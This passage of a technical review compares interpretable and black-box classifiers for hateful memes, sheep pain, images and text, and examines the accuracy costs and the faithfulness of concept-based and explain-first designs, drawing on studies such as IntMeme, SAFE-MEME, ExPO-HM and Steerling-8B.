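The complete system beats FLAVA by about 3 points of AUROC, but only because it keeps FLAVA as a second channel. When the label depends on the interpretation alone, AUROC is 1 to 3 points below FLAVA's. This gap is a reasonable estimate of how much AUROC is lost by relying on the written step on this dataset, since a person can then read everything the text classifier receives. The accuracy figures are less informative because the difference between 70.3% and 71.5% is six memes.

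The loss in accuracy varies with the dataset and the model that writes the interpretations. On MAMI, the misogynistic-meme dataset, classifying from interpretations alone scored 3 to 5.5 points below FLAVA. On HarMeme, where FLAVA scored 88.3, InstructBLIP's interpretations scored 83.0 and mPLUG-Owl's scored 88.7. InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl both date from 2023, so a newer model might reduce the loss further.

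Because of the second channel, IntMeme can also label a meme correctly when the interpretation is bad. One hateful meme described a crowd with rainbow flags as mentally ill. mPLUG-Owl interpreted it as being about people with mental illness and missed its target, but IntMeme still labeled it hateful. Although the interpretation is an explicit step, Hee and Lee still needed a post-hoc tool, LIME, to find out how the classifier used it. For this meme, LIME highlighted words in the interpretation such as "mentally" and "ill". Three students rated 150 interpretations and gave them an average of 3.2 out of 5 for accuracy.

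### Questions and answers

Nandi, Sharma and Chakraborty (2024), in *SAFE-MEME*, split the task into more steps. One version, SAFE-MEME-QA, writes questions about a meme, such as "Who is the target?", and then answers them. Another, SAFE-MEME-H, writes a description of the picture, decides whether the meme is hateful, and then decides whether the hate is explicit or implicit. Nandi and colleagues tested both on two datasets of their own, so the scores aren't comparable with those for Hateful Memes. MHS contains memes from the web, and MHS-Con pairs each picture with an explicitly hateful, an implicitly hateful and a benign caption. These are the macro-F1 scores:

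| Model | MHS | MHS-Con |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MEME-QA | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| SAFE-MEME-H | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Hate-CLIPper, best version on each dataset | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| T5-large, text only | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Explicit steps don't necessarily make a classifier less accurate. SAFE-MEME-QA beats Hate-CLIPper, a black box trained for the task, by 2 points on MHS and 5 on MHS-Con. The advantage on MHS may be partly luck, since Nandi and colleagues picked SAFE-MEME-QA as the best of eight designs on that dataset. On MHS-Con, SAFE-MEME-QA trails both closed models. MHS-Con is also a weaker test of combining image and text than Hateful Memes, because only its captions vary. This helps to explain how a text-only model could slightly outperform Hate-CLIPper on MHS-Con.

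Adding a further step, in which the system wrote a description of the picture before the question stage, lowered macro-F1 on MHS from 0.54 to 0.48. Each step can introduce errors that carry over into later steps.

The answers may also explain less than they appear to. One question is what kind of hate the meme contains, and the software copies the label from the answer. In the published equations, the network answers each question from that question and the picture, without receiving its other answers. Nothing in the design makes the answer naming the target lead to the answer "implicit hate", though a moderator who sees the first just above the second would probably assume that it did.

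### Writing the explanation first

Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *ExPO-HM* that meme detectors which explain first and label afterward had generally done worse than similar models trained to output the label directly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct labels didn't close the gap. They say this is partly because the explanations often identified the wrong target or the wrong kind of attack, which led to a wrong label. They add that a reward based only on the "hateful" or "not hateful" label gives the model very little information about how its reasoning went wrong.

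Their own method imitates the training of human moderators. The model first learns detailed categories from a policy manual, then practices explaining memes in those categories, and only later practices the yes-or-no decision. Training also rewards explanations that leave the model confident in a correct label. The measure of confidence is entropy,

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the possible labels and p is each label's probability once the explanation is written. With their settings, a correct label earns the full bonus of 0.2 when the model is at least about 98% sure, and no bonus when it is less than about 80% sure. Being sure of a wrong label brings a small penalty.

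Mei and colleagues report that this is the first explain-first system to beat direct detection on hateful memes. If so, the earlier loss of accuracy came at least partly from poor training, and explaining first doesn't have to reduce accuracy. But the bonus depends only on the label's probability, so it would equally reward a text that stated the label and gave no reason. Mei and colleagues judge the explanations by their similarity to ones that people wrote, which measures only plausibility. *Learn Before You Judge* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison to test another explainable detector.

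### Scores in 2026

Published scores on Hateful Memes haven't risen steadily. *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (2023) reports an AUROC of 87.0 and 78.8% accuracy for RGCL, a black box. *MemeTAG* (2026) reports 82.2 and 74.1% for a keyword-driven classifier, and lists a model with 72.7% accuracy as the next best. IntMeme's AUROC of 81.5 is close to *MemeTAG*'s and well below RGCL's. All three accuracies are below the 84.7% that people reached in 2020. The dataset has more than one test set, so a difference of a few points between papers may be due to the memes rather than the models.

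General-purpose models can do the task without special training, but they are not obviously more accurate than models trained for it. *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports about 75% accuracy for GPT-4o on Hateful Memes. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested leading models from April 2026 on 354 memes from HarMeme, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 78.8% accuracy and an AUROC of 77.8. FLAVA, a far smaller model that Hee and Lee trained for the task, reached 81.6% accuracy and an AUROC of 88.3, also on 354 test memes from HarMeme. Models released since April may have changed the order, but these results give little reason to assume that the largest black-box model is the most accurate.

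### Sheep in pain

Meme papers differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of explicit steps. A study of sheep comes closer. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, trained models to judge from a photograph whether a sheep was in no pain, moderate pain or severe pain. The models received only images, 484 in total, and all used the same kind of encoder and the same training schedule. The three most relevant designs were:

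- **No explanation.** The encoder turns each ear, eye and nose into a vector, and the classifier uses the average.
- **Clinical phrases with a bypass.** The model compares each part of the face with phrases from a veterinary pain scale, such as "ears rotated backward", and adds the result to that part's vector. The classifier still receives the original vector within the sum, so it can ignore the phrases.
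- **Concept bottleneck.** The classifier receives only eight scores, for concepts such as "eye partly closed".

Their main measure was Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the share of photographs the model classifies correctly, and e is the share it would get right by chance given how often it uses each label. Since 69% of the photographs show no pain, a model that always answered "no pain" would have an accuracy of 69% but a κ of 0.

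| Design | κ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.609 ± 0.046 | 83.1% |
| Phrases with a bypass | 0.578 ± 0.084 | 81.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.524 ± 0.077 | 80.4% |

The ± values are standard deviations over five ways of splitting the data. The ranges overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that any of these designs is better than the others. The designs do rank in the order one would expect if readable steps reduced performance, and the best estimate of the loss is 0.085 in κ, or just under 3 points of accuracy. The bottleneck lost that much even though it had more help in training, as the only model that learned from labels for the state of each ear, eye and nose.

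The model with the bypass scored better than the other explainable design, but its explanations did not show how it reached its predictions. Removing a phrase changed the score for the predicted label by about 0.0001, when such scores typically ranged from 1 to 10, even though the attention maps looked tidy and the gate that lets the phrases in stayed open. The most influential phrase agreed with the predicted level of pain in only 28 of 86 regions. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán found this by deleting phrases and rerunning the model, which takes very little time.

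The bottleneck's concept predictions were informative. It recognized 59% of partly closed eyes, although only 14% of eyes were partly closed, and 53% of rotated ears, although only 9% of ears were rotated. These figures for rare states are better evidence than its overall concept accuracy of 80.1%, which is below the 86.9% a model would score by always naming the most common state.

These meanings came from the concept labels, not the bottleneck. When the researchers trained the same design without those labels, κ stayed the same but concept accuracy fell to 10.9%. The classifier still depended entirely on eight numbers with clinical names, but the names no longer matched what the numbers measured. Letting the parts of the face exchange information within the model raised κ by 0.078 but lowered concept accuracy by 0.110, because the score for an ear then partly described the eyes and nose.

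### Two ways to recover accuracy

The simplest way to recover lost accuracy is to add a deliberate bypass, giving the label predictor some unnamed numbers alongside the concept scores, as Espinosa Zarlenga did with the bird photographs. Tapli and colleagues object that part of the prediction then no longer depends on anything a person can understand. The share that bypasses the concepts varies. In the sheep model, it was nearly all of the prediction, while IntMeme got about 3 points of AUROC from its written channel. A developer can estimate the share by training the model with each channel alone, as Hee and Lee did. Blanking one channel in the finished model takes less time but may give the label predictor an input unlike those it was trained on.

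A black-box teacher can raise accuracy without a bypass. The developer trains an ordinary classifier first and then trains the concept model to match its output probabilities as well as the correct labels. For a photograph of a fox, the correct label is just "fox". The teacher might output 0.7 for "fox", 0.25 for "coyote" and almost nothing for "toaster", which also contains information about which labels resemble each other. Researchers call this knowledge distillation. Tapli and colleagues measured its effect on two sets of photographs:

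| Dataset | Concept model | Concept model with teacher | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 (100 kinds of object) | 82.3% | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | 33.6% | 35.4% | 47.3% |

The teacher closed about a third of the gap on the first dataset and an eighth on the second. The choice of models mattered more. With a newer image encoder and a different vision-language model to supply the concept scores, the concept model reached 96.1% on ImageNet100, compared with 96.6% for a black-box model using the same encoder.

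Learning from a teacher harms the explanation less than a bypass does, because the label still depends only on the concept scores. In this design, the model learns the concept scores first and the teacher affects only the layer that turns them into a label, so the teacher can't add hidden information to the scores. But it could help that layer use information that has already leaked into them, and Tapli and colleagues say that models trained this way still need testing for leakage. The same concern applies to the near-tie at 96%.

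In AnyBottle, the teacher also chooses the concepts. Stammer and colleagues report that, averaged over six image datasets, their concept model used 145 concepts and was 0.4 points less accurate than its teacher. With randomly chosen concepts, it needed 231 and was 2.1 points less accurate. On two text datasets, the concept model was within 0.2 points of a teacher trained for the task. None of the datasets combined images with text.

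This method copies the teacher's faults along with its accuracy. If the teacher relies on a watermark, the software will search for a concept that reproduces that reliance. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a short list of named concepts should make such a shortcut easier to notice. A weak teacher also limits the concept model's accuracy. On sentences from medical abstracts, a teacher not trained for the task was about 28% accurate. The concept model reached 44%, while a simple linear classifier using all the available concepts reached 71%.

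The resulting explanation describes the concept model, not its teacher. If a company kept using the teacher for predictions but showed users the concept model's reasons, it would be giving them post-hoc explanations.

### Steerling-8B

These experiments used small classifiers. As part of its work on Steerling-8B, a language model with built-in concepts, Guide Labs tested whether the loss of accuracy grows with model size. Steerling-8B reads and generates only text, so the results are indirect evidence about image-and-text classifiers.

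A concept module sits between the main network and the last layer. The score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from the representations in that module. Some representations stand for named concepts, and others hold whatever those concepts miss, so this model also has a bypass around them. The named concepts come from a library of more than 33,000, and software labeled over a trillion tokens of training text with them, a step an ordinary language model doesn't need.

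Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs trained language models with and without the concept module, using amounts of computation that ranged over three orders of magnitude. Some models predicted the next word, and others filled in masked words. In both kinds, the module reduced performance by a small amount that stayed the same as computation increased. By the company's measures, models with the module also became easier to interpret with more computation. They predicted concepts more accurately and passed more of their output through the named ones.

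Guide Labs then trained Steerling-8B itself, on about 1.35 trillion tokens. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. If the other models averaged 60%, for example, Steerling-8B would have scored at least 54%. This comparison shows that such a model can be useful, but it doesn't isolate the concepts' effect on accuracy, because the smaller amount of computation could account for the whole gap. The matched experiments are better evidence of that effect.

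Guide Labs builds models of this kind and chose the measures of interpretability, so an independent replication would be valuable. The company also projects that the concept module, which makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, would make up less than 1% in the largest models, but it hasn't trained one that large. A version for memes would face a further difficulty, because its training labels would have to cover ideas that appear only when a picture and a caption are combined.

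### Do people make better decisions?

If a person makes the final decision, a slightly less accurate model could still lead to better results. In the two studies by Bogani and colleagues, participants each judged ten emails or ten photographs of sparrows. The researchers chose the examples so that the model was right about eight of the ten. These are the participants' own accuracies:

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
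|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

The three groups with help did not differ significantly from one another in either study. For sparrows, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone, but the group that saw only the label did not. The model alone would have scored 80%, so even the best groups scored only about 3 points higher.

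The clearest benefit was a 13-point advantage from seeing the concepts on emails that the model had misjudged. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and it didn't recur in the sparrow study. The only significant differences there were on photographs that the model had classified correctly, where any kind of help was better than none.

About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the sparrow study). Participants changed concepts the model had got wrong more often than those it had got right, 22% versus 9% with emails and 33% versus 5% with sparrows. The changes seem to have helped only with sparrows, where participants were right 88% of the time when they changed something and 79% when they didn't. With emails, the figures were 82% and 83% respectively. This may be because a striped chest is visible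 in a photograph, while "time pressure" in an email is partly a matter of opinion.

Accuracy on sparrows rises to 86% when people who never changed a concept are excluded, significantly above the 79% for the label-only group. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that people who use the controls may simply be more attentive, although excluding the same kind of participant made no such difference with emails. Using the controls may also have made people trust the model slightly less. In both studies, participants who had changed concepts rated it lower than the label-only group did on one question, whether it could do the task better than a novice. Lower trust isn't necessarily bad, given that the model was wrong about one example in five.

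The studies of highlights described earlier can be compared only roughly with the study by Bogani and colleagues. Ribeiro and colleagues, with the wolves in snow, and Adebayo and colleagues, with the dog breeds, tested whether people could judge a classifier, while Bogani and colleagues tested whether people could judge individual cases with a classifier's help. Highlights might do better or worse than concepts on that second task.

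The dog-breed study directly compared highlights with concepts, and TCAV's concept scores did better. But TCAV is applied to black-box models after training, so the advantage came from naming a concept rather than building it into the model.
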